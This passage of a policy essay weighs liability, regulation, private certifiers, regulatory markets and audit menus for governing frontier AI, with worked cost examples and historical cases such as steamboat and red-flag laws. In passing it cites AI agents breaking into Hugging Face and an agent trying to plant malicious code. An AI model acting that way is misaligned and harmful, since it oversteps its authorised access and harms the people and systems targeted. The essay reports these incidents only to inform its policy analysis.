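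But liability gives a developer too little reason to take precautions when it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth $1 billion a year to the people at risk. A developer with $50 billion to lose saves only $50 million a year in expected damages, so it will not spend more than that on the precaution. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It gets worse as the disaster gets bigger, because the developer's possible loss stays the same.

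A developer may also escape being sued. People who lose money to a fraud or a cyberattack often won't know which model the criminals used, or even that they used one. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages in the cases that reach court. If victims can trace one case in five, the developer should pay five times the harm. But the judge then has to estimate how many cases victims failed to trace, and the higher damages make it more likely that the developer cannot pay.

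Running costs are harder to compare. Courts act only after harm has happened, while inspectors have to check firms that never hurt anyone. Shavell concludes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce. But each case is expensive. Several estimates suggest that delivering a dollar to a victim costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses. Ball compares this with an American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, in which an estimated 85% of the money reaches victims.

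Shavell's comparison supports liability for most of the harm that AI does, such as leaking a client's data or giving a company faulty software. The victims know that something has gone wrong, and the developer can pay. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the developer could not pay for all the harm and might never be sued. Shavell thought that serious hazards to health and the environment usually need direct regulation for reasons like these.

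Governments can use both liability and regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984), regulators make mistakes because they know too little about the risk, and liability fails because some injurers escape suit or can't pay, so using both is generally better than using either alone. An official who knows only that every frontier developer needs some protection against theft can require a minimum, and liability can push a developer with unusually dangerous models to do more. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, takes the compatible view that neither courts nor regulators are better in general, and argues that the choice depends on how well the particular institution copes with missing knowledge and bad incentives.

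### Disasters too large to pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks liability can be extended to cover catastrophes. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He argues that American law falls short because it usually requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm in the case.

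Weil's proposal in *Your AI Breaks It?* has three parts. First, developers would face strict liability, because he considers training and deploying frontier models abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Second, developers would have to carry liability insurance, with larger amounts for models with more dangerous capabilities. Third, courts would award punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

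The punitive damages are meant to solve the judgment-proof problem. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which nobody could collect compensation. Courts would therefore make developers pay for that risk in advance, whenever a related but smaller accident happened. Suppose releasing a model carries a 10% chance of a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million. If the developer must pay $1 billion in punitive damages when the smaller accident happens, its expected punitive damages are also $100 million (10% of $1 billion). It would pay compensation for the accident itself as well. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim as making developers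 expect to pay out roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

The arithmetic works, but it requires a lot of central knowledge. Strict liability was attractive because a court needed only to observe the harm. Now a judge or jury has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the right figure is 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the damages should be $100 million, and if it is 0.1%, they should be $10 billion. Weil can fairly reply that a regulator needs the same estimate to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, and that the court at least has a real accident to study and two sides with reason to bring evidence. Even so, honest experts could differ on the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

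Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without making a disaster less likely. Weil concedes this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would base the damages largely on how strongly the two risks are correlated, so that a developer would save most by preventing accidents that share a cause with the disaster. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of case he has in mind, because it harmed an identifiable company and the agents' behaviour could have led to something worse. It would be harder to sue over the attempt by an agent in London to plant malicious code, since the maintainer refused the code and no one suffered a loss.

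Some catastrophes may give no such warning. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works less well in those cases and that it cannot deal with races between developers. If one company's release makes its rivals hurry and cut corners, no court could sensibly hold the first company liable for what the rivals do.

Compulsory insurance would shift some of the knowledge to insurers. An insurer that can see which safeguards a developer uses will charge less for good ones. Shavell (2005) finds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that insurance requirements tend to improve precautions when insurers can observe those precautions. If insurers can't observe them, a fully insured developer has little reason to be careful. Insurers would also have to price disasters without past claims to go on, and somebody would have to measure each model's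 dangerous capabilities to decide how much cover it needs. Even a very large policy would not cover the deaths of a million people, an example Weil uses in Noema.

Ball opposes making developers liable for what their customers do with a model. He likens AI to electricity and the telephone, which people use for almost everything. The victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Ball imagines a world of apes where someone finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone does with it.

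The comparison is fair for ordinary uses of AI, but developers that run models on their own machines know and control more than a phone company does, since they see what users ask and already refuse some requests. Ball's point is stronger for open-weight models. A plaintiff can always argue that the developer would have taken more care by keeping the model closed, so he expects even a negligence rule to work like strict liability for these developers.

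He also fears that judges and juries without expertise would write the first AI safety standards from whichever cases happened to reach them, and that one bad ruling could delay the American industry for months. This argument about missing knowledge applies more strongly to negligence than to strict liability, because under strict liability nobody has to set a standard of care.

### Private certifiers

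Ball proposes instead that private bodies judge how careful developers are. A legislature would create a commission to license several of these bodies, each of which would publish its own technical standards for safety and security. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them annually. While a developer held a certificate, nobody could sue it in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

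A developer would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier withdrew the certificate. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI could still have faced a suit over the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Ball would also consider limiting the protection to smaller disasters, such as those that destroy less than $500 million of property. Above that level, a court might presume that a certified developer had been careful but let the victims prove otherwise.

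In theory, the commission would need to know little about AI models, because the certifiers would write the safety standards and do the testing. Ball expects them to use AI to create tests and monitor developers. Because the certifiers would compete, they would have a reason to find cheaper and better methods. This applies Hayek's idea of competition as a discovery procedure to regulation itself, since nobody knows yet how best to oversee a frontier developer.

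But developers choose and pay their certifiers, so a certifier could attract business by being lenient. As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it has certified. If a lax certifier lets one client cause a major harm, its other clients could then be sued too. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

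Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. If three of the five largest developers used the same certifier, the commission could punish that certifier only by removing protection from most of the American frontier industry in a single day, and the companies would lobby hard against that. Developers are easy to find because there are so few of them, but this also makes for a poor certification market, since a certifier with two clients loses half its income if one leaves.

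The scheme also gives developers little reason to accept audits if they expect few successful lawsuits, because they join to avoid being sued. And when a certified developer's model is misused, victims who could otherwise have recovered money from the developer would bear the loss, unless whoever misused it could be found and could pay. In exchange, the public would get precautions that it relies on someone else to check.

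### Buying regulation from a licensed firm

In a related scheme, governments would require companies to join a private regulator and would decide what these regulators have to achieve. Hadfield and Clark (2026) describe it in *Regulatory Markets*. They first published a version in December 2019, and it has since helped inspire Ball's scheme. They think governments have a technical deficit, meaning that they know too little to turn their aims into technical requirements. Leaving the work to industry creates a "democratic deficit", because companies then decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

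Under this mechanism, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. Private regulators work out what a company must do to achieve it, and the government licenses those that can show their methods work. Every company covered by the law must then hire one of these licensed regulators. A bank, for example, might let its regulator sample transactions automatically. If the outcomes are bad, the government suspends the regulator's licence and its customers move to another regulator.

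Hadfield (2026) applies the scheme to biological weapons in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. The government might require that a model pose no greater risk of helping a non-state group develop such a weapon than other tools do. Private regulators would design the tests and run them on developers' models. Hadfield argues that officials can judge performance without knowing which method produces it.

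That works when the outcome is common and easy to count. A city with self-driving cars has accidents every week, so an official can soon tell whether a private regulator's customers have fewer than human drivers do. Catastrophes are too rare to count like this. If the chance of one is 1% a year, a private regulator that does nothing useful still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. An official would need roughly 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1%.

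The official would have to judge something that can be measured sooner, such as uplift, but even the Boston laboratory trial could not settle how much uplift models give. If two private regulators disagreed about whether a model met Hadfield's standard, the government would need to know whose tests to believe, which is the difficulty Hayek saw in choosing the experts. Licensing certifiers does not remove that difficulty either, although choosing among a few expert bodies is probably easier than doing their work.

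Hadfield accepts that the whole system depends on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators. She thinks this is easier than regulating developers directly, because the government can demand any data from a licensed regulator, because there will probably be fewer regulators than regulated companies, and because rival regulators will expose each other's exaggerations. Having fewer bodies to oversee helps in an economy full of companies that use AI, but not much with five frontier developers, since three private regulators would hardly be easier to watch than five firms.

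American stockbrokers already have something similar. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private membership body, writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. A government agency approves the rules. This shows that a state can delegate the detailed work and still keep control. It is weaker evidence for a market, because the authority has no competitors and the government does not judge it by outcomes.

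The people behind these proposals also have interests in them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be among the companies regulated. Hadfield (2026) lists a post as senior adviser at Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his version. These ties are no reason to dismiss the argument, but they matter more than usual because it concerns who should be trusted to oversee whom.

Hadfield has a simpler proposal for a government that doesn't yet know what to require. Developers would register their most advanced models and tell officials, in confidence, how much computation and data they used, what tests they ran and what dangers they know of. They would not have to meet any standard. Businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so customers would do much of the enforcement. If a serious danger appeared, officials could suspend a model's registration and quickly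 stop its sale. Officials need very little knowledge to start a registry. But it collects only what developers have already found, and officials still have to decide whether a danger is real before suspending a model.

### Choices that reveal what a firm knows

All these schemes need somebody to examine the developer. Economists have another way to get information from people who would rather not give it, which is to offer them a choice and see what they pick. Car insurers do this when they offer a cheaper policy that leaves the customer to pay the first few thousand pounds of any loss. Careful drivers are more likely than careless ones to take it.

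Roland Fryer, an economist at Harvard, proposed this for AI in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, he starts from the fact that a regulator often cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that the company exploits this. He says companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms that chose better on merit than people did, because the legal risk was too great. Uniform rules put the same burden on every company, so they reveal little about which ones are dangerous.

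Fryer would offer developers two tracks. On track A, a developer gets lighter rules but must open itself fully to a certified auditor, and it faces a ruinous penalty if it has hidden something. On track B, it can keep its secrets but has to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose there is a safe developer and a risky one, and an accident at either would cost $10 billion. The yearly chance of an accident is 0.1% at the safe developer and 2% at the risky one. Being audited costs $2 million, and the penalty for a hidden danger is $400 million. The auditor has an 80% chance of finding the danger at the risky developer and a 1% chance of wrongly reporting one at the safe developer.

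| | Expected cost on track A | Expected cost on track B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | $2 million + 1% of $400 million = $6 million | 0.1% of $10 billion = $10 million |
| Risky developer | $2 million + 80% of $400 million = $322 million | 2% of $10 billion = $200 million |

The safe developer chooses the audit and the risky one chooses to pay for harm. Their choices let officials tell them apart without assessing the risk themselves, and officials can then watch the risky one more closely. Officials also don't need to set the penalty precisely, because any amount between about $250 million and $800 million leads the two developers to make these choices.

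They do need a good auditor. If the auditor found the hidden danger only 20% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $990 million to keep the risky developer off track A. But any penalty above $800 million would also drive away the safe developer, because of the 1% chance of a false alarm, so no penalty would separate the two. Much of the difficulty with frontier models is finding a good enough auditor.

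Track B also works only if developers can pay. If the accident would cost $1 trillion and the risky developer has only $50 billion to lose, its expected payment is $1 billion a year, while the expected cost to everybody else is $20 billion a year. Track B is meant to make dangerous companies pay for the risks they create, but the most dangerous ones would pay only a small share.

The most serious difficulty is that a developer's choice reveals only what it believes. A careless driver usually has some idea of being careless, but a frontier developer may sincerely think its chance of an accident is 0.1% when it is really 2%, and so choose the audit. The auditor might find the danger, but the developer's own staff had better access to the model and missed it. This worry is realistic, since Anthropic could not rule out dangers in some of its own models. Menus work best at revealing what companies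 know but hide, such as a skipped test or a weak safeguard.

Legislatures have so far enacted the more familiar instruments. Private certifiers, regulatory markets and menus remain proposals for frontier AI.

| Instrument | What the government must know | Main failure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rules | Which precautions work, at the time of writing | They go out of date, and firms obey only the wording | In force in part, for example deadlines for reporting incidents |
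| Broad principles | The aim, and enough to judge whether a firm has met it | Officials may accept a weak precaution | In force in the EU and California |
| Negligence | How much care was worth taking, and how much the developer took | Courts set the wrong standard, and some developers cannot pay or escape suit | Ordinary tort law already applies |
| Strict liability | Who caused the harm and how large it was | The largest disasters exceed what any developer can pay | In force for activities such as blasting; proposed for frontier AI |
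| Punitive damages for near misses | The chance of a disaster, and how it relates to smaller accidents | Nobody can estimate the chance well, and some disasters give no warning | Proposed; current American law limits such damages |
| Registration of models | Which developers to cover | Developers report only dangers they have found | Proposed in the United States; China registers algorithms and chatbots |
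| Licensed private certifiers | Whether a certifier is competent and independent | Too few clients for real competition, and a licence too costly to revoke | Proposed |
| Regulatory markets | The outcome it wants, and whether a private regulator achieves it | Nobody can observe rare disasters often enough to judge | Proposed; stockbrokers have a single private regulator |
| Menus of obligations | The rough range of risks, and how accurate the auditor is | Developers may not know their own risk | Proposed |

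## When nobody knows the risk, should a government act or wait?

A government that has chosen between rules, liability and private certifiers still has to decide when to use them. Suppose a developer wants to release a model and nobody knows whether it is dangerous. Officials must either allow the release and risk serious harm, or hold it back and risk the public losing a lot by waiting.

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, describe a debate between two poles: "we don't know enough; do nothing" and "we know enough; regulate today". But not knowing enough is just as good a reason to release nothing as to do nothing. To get from ignorance to a policy, each side also needs a belief about which mistake would be worse. The strict form of the precautionary principle treats any change as harmful until proven harmless. Winter and Bullock prefer to start from the observation that new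 technologies have usually, though not always, benefited society in the long run, but they admit that this is almost as rough a guide. It is least reliable for technologies that could kill millions of people at once, because there have been few of them to learn from.

### When early rules misfire

Critics of early regulation argue that the public notices the harm regulators allow more than the harm they cause by delay. If the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug that proves harmful, the public blames the agency. If the agency holds back a drug that would have saved lives, nobody can say which patients died for lack of it. Dickinson concludes that officials have more to fear from approving too soon than from waiting too long, so they will often be too cautious. An agency that licensed frontier models would have the same incentive. But the benefits of successful precautions are just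 as hard to see. If a filter stops someone from using a model to start an epidemic, the people it saved never find out, and the developer's customers notice only that the filter blocks some harmless questions.

A mistaken law can also last a long time. In 1986 Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against hackers who broke into government computers, and made "exceeding authorized access" an offence. A 1996 amendment extended it to nearly every computer on the internet. Once most people worked at computers, an employee who broke company policy by checking her private email was arguably also breaking a federal hacking law. The Supreme Court didn't reject that reading until 2021. Dickinson blames writing laws for particular technologies. But the problem was the law's very broad wording, and Dickinson usually prefers general laws to narrow ones.

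Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, describes a much older case, Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. The Act required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle carrying a red flag, and it limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons and had already been involved in fatal accidents. Members disagreed about how far ahead the flag should be, and one thought that ten miles an hour would cause less obstruction in London than two. The law made no exception for the much lighter motor cars built in the 1880s and 1890s, and Parliament kept the flag requirement until 1896. Many commentators have said that this lost Britain its early lead in cars, though Lindsey does not try to prove it.

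Winter and Bullock's own example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. In 1987 Sony introduced a digital tape that could hold perfect copies of music, and record companies feared that people would stop buying originals. According to Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026), Congress responded by requiring digital music recorders to include a lock that allowed copies of an original but not copies of those copies. Their makers also had to pay 2% of the price into a fund for musicians, songwriters and the music industry. But the law covered only machines meant mainly for recording music. People soon copied music on ordinary computers instead, a court ruled that the law did not cover MP3 players either, and by 2015 the fund was empty.

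Winter and Bullock use the episode to illustrate how badly governments predict technology, but it is a poor example of an unforeseeable future. According to Authors Alliance, any technologist could have told Congress in 1992 that digital music would not stay on music machines. Congress could have avoided the mistake by asking, so the case supports learning before acting at least as well as it supports doing nothing.

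Winter and Bullock also discuss nuclear power, which they think regulation has made too expensive to compete. They think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented, though nobody can trace any one of those deaths to a regulator. But nuclear technology also shows the limits of not regulating, since hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. Winter and Bullock say that detailed rules for such weapons would have been foolish before anyone was developing them, but that some regulation became unavoidable once somebody was. The comparison with AI is limited because an official can tell a power station from a bomb, whereas a single frontier model might help design both a vaccine and a virus.

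Critics who favour waiting may still want government to be active. ICLE (the International Center for Law & Economics) recommends "strategic forbearance" for its option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more facts arrive. Its model is a 2004 law on commercial human spaceflight, which barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety rules for the new industry until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to explain the risks to passengers in writing and get their consent. Meanwhile, the agency licensed launches, investigated accidents and collected the data it would need to write better rules.

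However, the agency kept its power to enforce safety standards for the general public. Congress treated passengers differently from people on the ground because the passengers had chosen to fly. Most of the people a dangerous model might kill are like the people on the ground, in that they haven't chosen to take the risk.

Option value can also justify holding back a model, because a developer that waits can still release it later. Much depends on whether the law or the release is harder to reverse. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky", because businesses and officials organise themselves around a law and then resist changing it. Still, a legislature can repeal a bad law, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Officials can be less cautious about a model that its developer offers only through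 its own service, because the developer can switch it off.

### Mistakes that people can survive

The case for waiting assumes that people will learn from what goes wrong. America learned to regulate steamboats this way. On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. That July, Congress required safety inspections but did not define "safe", and standards varied widely. The law left local judges to appoint the inspectors, but the judges knew little about boilers, and many of the people who did had a financial interest in building them.

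In July 1852 at least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Congress passed a stricter law 33 days later, requiring pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers, but local officials still enforced it unevenly. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, running with a badly patched boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871, and Lindsey reports that steamboat safety never again needed a massive reform.

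Both sides can use this story. The first law was hasty and vague, as critics of regulation would expect. But leaving the details to the man on the spot had failed, and a central body with its own experts did better. Congress also got three attempts, because each disaster left survivors to question and a country that could still pass a better law.

Trial and error works if somebody notices the error, can trace its cause, and still has time to correct it. Competition between firms usually meets these conditions, because a bad product ruins one company and the others learn from it. A virus made with a model's help might kill millions before anyone knew a model was involved. If people lost control of a system much more capable than they are, they might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

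The Chicago-trained economist who has come to doubt that markets can handle such systems begins the argument with a bakery. If the bakery's noise annoys the neighbours, they can bargain with the owner or move away. If its smoke pollutes a whole city, there are too many people to bargain, but a city government can measure the smoke and limit it. Pollution that spreads around the world requires governments to cooperate, which they do badly. If the profits come now and the harm much later, politicians have little reason to act. And if people cannot agree that the pollution is harmful, a conscientious government may not know what to do. AI that threatens human survival combines all these difficulties.

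Competition then makes it hard for anybody to stop. A developer expects a rival to overtake it if it slows down. An engineer expects somebody almost as good to take her job if she resigns, so she may feel justified in continuing work that she thinks will probably kill everyone. On this account, developers might keep racing even if everybody involved saw the danger and would accept being poorer to reduce it. The economist would consider letting developers agree to slow down, while admitting that this could make them dangerously powerful.

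This is a strong argument against relying on the market, but it does not show that governments would do better. It depends partly on politicians being short-sighted and countries failing to cooperate. It also assumes that the harm from delay is mainly lost wealth, while Winter and Bullock point out that delay could also lead to deaths. A powerful model in good hands might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and a richer society may spend more on protecting itself. Winter and Bullock add that if democracies restrict their own developers, authoritarian states will almost certainly continue developing AI.

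Some scholars try to settle the question by treating extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it settles the question for AI, since a model might also prevent an extinction. If both regulating and not regulating risk an infinite loss, the comparison gives no answer. They object less to the European Union's version of the precautionary principle, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate.

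### What a test is worth

If the possible losses are finite, a government can work out when delay is worthwhile and how much it should pay to learn more. Suppose it can hold back a model for a year while hospitals and DNA suppliers prepare. The delay would cost the public $10 billion in lost benefits, but it would prevent a disaster that otherwise has a chance p of happening and would do $1,000 billion of harm. On average, the delay is worthwhile when p is above 1% (10 ÷ 1,000).

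Now suppose officials think that p is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%. The average is 1.25%, so releasing the model costs $12.5 billion in expected harm. Delay costs $10 billion whatever p is, so without more information they should delay. A perfect test would tell them which figure is right. If p is 0.5%, they release the model and expect $5 billion of harm. If it is 2%, they delay and lose $10 billion. The average expected loss is then $7.5 billion, compared with $10 billion without the test, so the test is worth up to $2.5 billion, even though it shows only how likely the disaster is and not whether it will happen. That is 250 times what CAISI, the American testing centre, was due to receive in 2026, though the figure depends on the assumptions of an invented example.

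The value of the test changes with the size of the disaster:

| Harm if disaster happens | Best choice without a test | Average cost without a test | Average cost with a perfect test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Release | $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $800 billion | Either | $10 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| $1,000 billion | Delay | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
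| $1,600 billion | Delay | $10 billion | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| $10,000 billion | Delay | $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. When the harm is $10 trillion, even the lower chance justifies delay, so officials gain nothing by learning which chance is right. More research doesn't satisfy people at either end of the debate, partly because those who expect an enormous disaster would delay whatever the results, and those who expect a small one would go ahead.

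Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose the harm is $1,000 billion again and the test is right 80% of the time. After a "low" result, the average chance of harm is 0.8%, so officials release the model and expect $8 billion of harm. After a "high" result, they delay, which costs $10 billion. The average cost is $9 billion, so the test is worth only $1 billion. If it is right less than two thirds of the time, it is worth nothing, because officials should delay whatever the result. Trusting such a test can even do damage. If it is right 60% of the time, the chance of harm after a "low" result is still 1.1%, so officials who release the model expect to lose $11 billion instead of $10 billion.

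A slow test is also less valuable. If officials hold the model back for six months to get the result, the public has lost $5 billion by the time the model passes, and releasing it still carries $5 billion of expected harm. Officials would have done just as well to delay it for the full year without testing. The Boston laboratory trial took longer than six months to produce results.

The cost of delay matters as much as the harm the model might cause. If an earlier release would have prevented $5 billion of expected harm from some other disaster, as Winter and Bullock think possible, the full cost of delay is $15 billion. At that cost, officials should release the model if they have no way to test it.

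They may not be able to put numbers on these chances. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Howell counted 767 uses of "risk" in the EU's AI Act and found that the Act mentions uncertainty only in the legal sense. In Howell's view, both the Act and the 2023 American executive order rest on the mistaken assumption that developers know what dangers their systems pose, and good decisions under uncertainty would need judgement and tacit knowledge as well as paperwork. That criticism is reasonable, but an official who refuses to name a probability still has to release the model or hold it back. In the example, either choice makes sense only if she has some belief about whether the chance is above or below 1%.

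### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock's April 2026 essay, recommends that governments avoid restrictive rules for now and spend heavily on being able to regulate well later. It assumes that AI might, within ten years, change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them. It also assumes that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that a competent regulator takes years to build, so governments must start building one before the systems exist.

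Winter and Bullock propose these measures:

| Measure | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Require frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive facts to a government office, and later add audits |
| Whistleblower protection | Protect staff who report a serious danger, even if their employer has broken no law |
| Information sharing | Set up secure channels between agencies, allies and developers, and make clear that companies may share safety information without breaking competition law |
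| Flexible rules | Let an agency define and update terms such as "frontier model", and write some duties that begin only when a stated event happens |
| Evaluations | Give CAISI a basis in law, more money and a wider role, and support independent testers |
| Security | Set voluntary standards for protecting models and research secrets from theft, and make them a condition of government contracts |
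| Hiring | Recruit more experts than current work requires, pay them better, and keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies |
| State laws | Avoid blocking American states' AI laws before a federal approach is ready to replace them |

Many of these measures are modest. Winter and Bullock's radical claim is that governments should be ready to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on them. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure because the possible gain is so large.

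The example of the test suggests a limit to what governments should spend on information, since information is worth only what it saves by improving decisions. But a staff of experts can help with many decisions, including some that nobody has thought of yet. Judging by the budgets of CAISI and its British counterpart, governments are probably a long way from that limit.

### Is information cheap?

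The plan depends on gathering information without hindering innovation much. Reporting requirements seem to meet that condition. A federal rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government roughly one email every few months. Developers asked for changes to the details but did not oppose the idea. The rule lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Compliance may also be getting cheaper because AI can do more of the work, as *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) argues.

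Dickinson and Frazier are less optimistic about paperwork. They point to the environmental impact statements that American law requires for some projects. Each may cost $250,000 to $2 million, and nobody has measured the benefits well. A company like OpenAI could easily absorb even $2 million, but that could ruin a small firm, and ICLE warns that compliance costs keep small competitors out. The more optimistic assumption is therefore safest for duties that apply only to the largest developers.

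Winter and Bullock accept that some safety measures hinder innovation. Among their own proposals, evaluations are the most likely to do so if developers have to wait for the results before releasing a model, because the wait delays the model's benefits. Developers can file a report, by contrast, without delaying a release.

Information is also useless to officials who can't understand it. Dickinson and Frazier argue that if a law requires disclosures without funding experts to read them, the public gets only the appearance of oversight. They suggest a "sunrise clause", under which a duty starts only when the agency can enforce it, and a "sunset clause", under which the duty expires unless the legislature renews it. Winter and Bullock also want governments to hire experts early, but they expect agencies to become competent partly by handling reports. If officials need reports to learn from,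 a sunrise clause that delays the reports could also delay the expertise. A government could avoid this by first requiring a few simple reports and hiring people from AI developers to read them.

### Will the warning come in time?

A government that holds off on restrictions is also relying on learning of a danger early enough to act. The larger the possible disaster, the more reliable the warnings must be. This example again uses the average chance of 1.25% and assumes that, after a timely warning, the government can still prevent the disaster for $10 billion. If the disaster would do $1,000 billion of harm, relying on warnings is better than delaying the model now as long as they come in time in more than about 20% of cases. If it would do $10,000 billion of harm, they must come in time in more than about 92% of cases.

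Nothing governments have built so far is likely to be that reliable. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote the EU's definition of a serious incident for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models, so it may miss events like the break-in at Hugging Face. Warnings can also fail to leave a company, as reportedly happened at OpenAI, where whistleblower protection might have helped. Even if a warning reached officials, they would need the power to act on it, and Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

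Their own account of human psychology makes the problem worse. They argue that people underestimate exponential growth, as some epidemiologists did with COVID-19 in early 2020, and that AI systems that help build better ones could bring sudden leaps in ability. They conclude that governments must build capacity before the risks are unmistakable, because by then it may be too late. But by the same reasoning, officials may also be late in deciding that the time for restrictions has come.

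Winter and Bullock answer this best with duties that begin when a stated event happens. For example, a legislature could decide now that nobody may publish a model's parameters if an agreed test shows that the model doubles a novice's chance of making a virus. Officials would not need to wait for a new law when the danger appeared. But somebody has to choose the event and the test in advance, and the history of compute thresholds suggests that the choice would need frequent correction.

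People who want strict rules now can object that the plan keeps the government's legal options open but doesn't stop developers from taking steps that can't be undone. For example, none of the measures in the table would prevent a developer from releasing an open-weight model next week. Bullock (2026) grants that someone who is confident that restrictions would do more good than harm may reasonably find the plan too weak, but argues that even they should prefer it to the status quo. That is true unless the plan replaces stronger action, which could happen if legislators who have paid for a testing centre feel that they have dealt with AI.

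Libertarians fear the opposite, that officials who gain new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock admits nobody can promise that officials won't abuse their new authority. He and Winter would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. They think the American government has already appeared to abuse such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation, which shows the fear is reasonable. But keeping officials ignorant would not stop them from regulating after a disaster. Congress knew very little about boilers when it passed the vague steamboat law of 1838, less than eleven weeks after the *Moselle* exploded.
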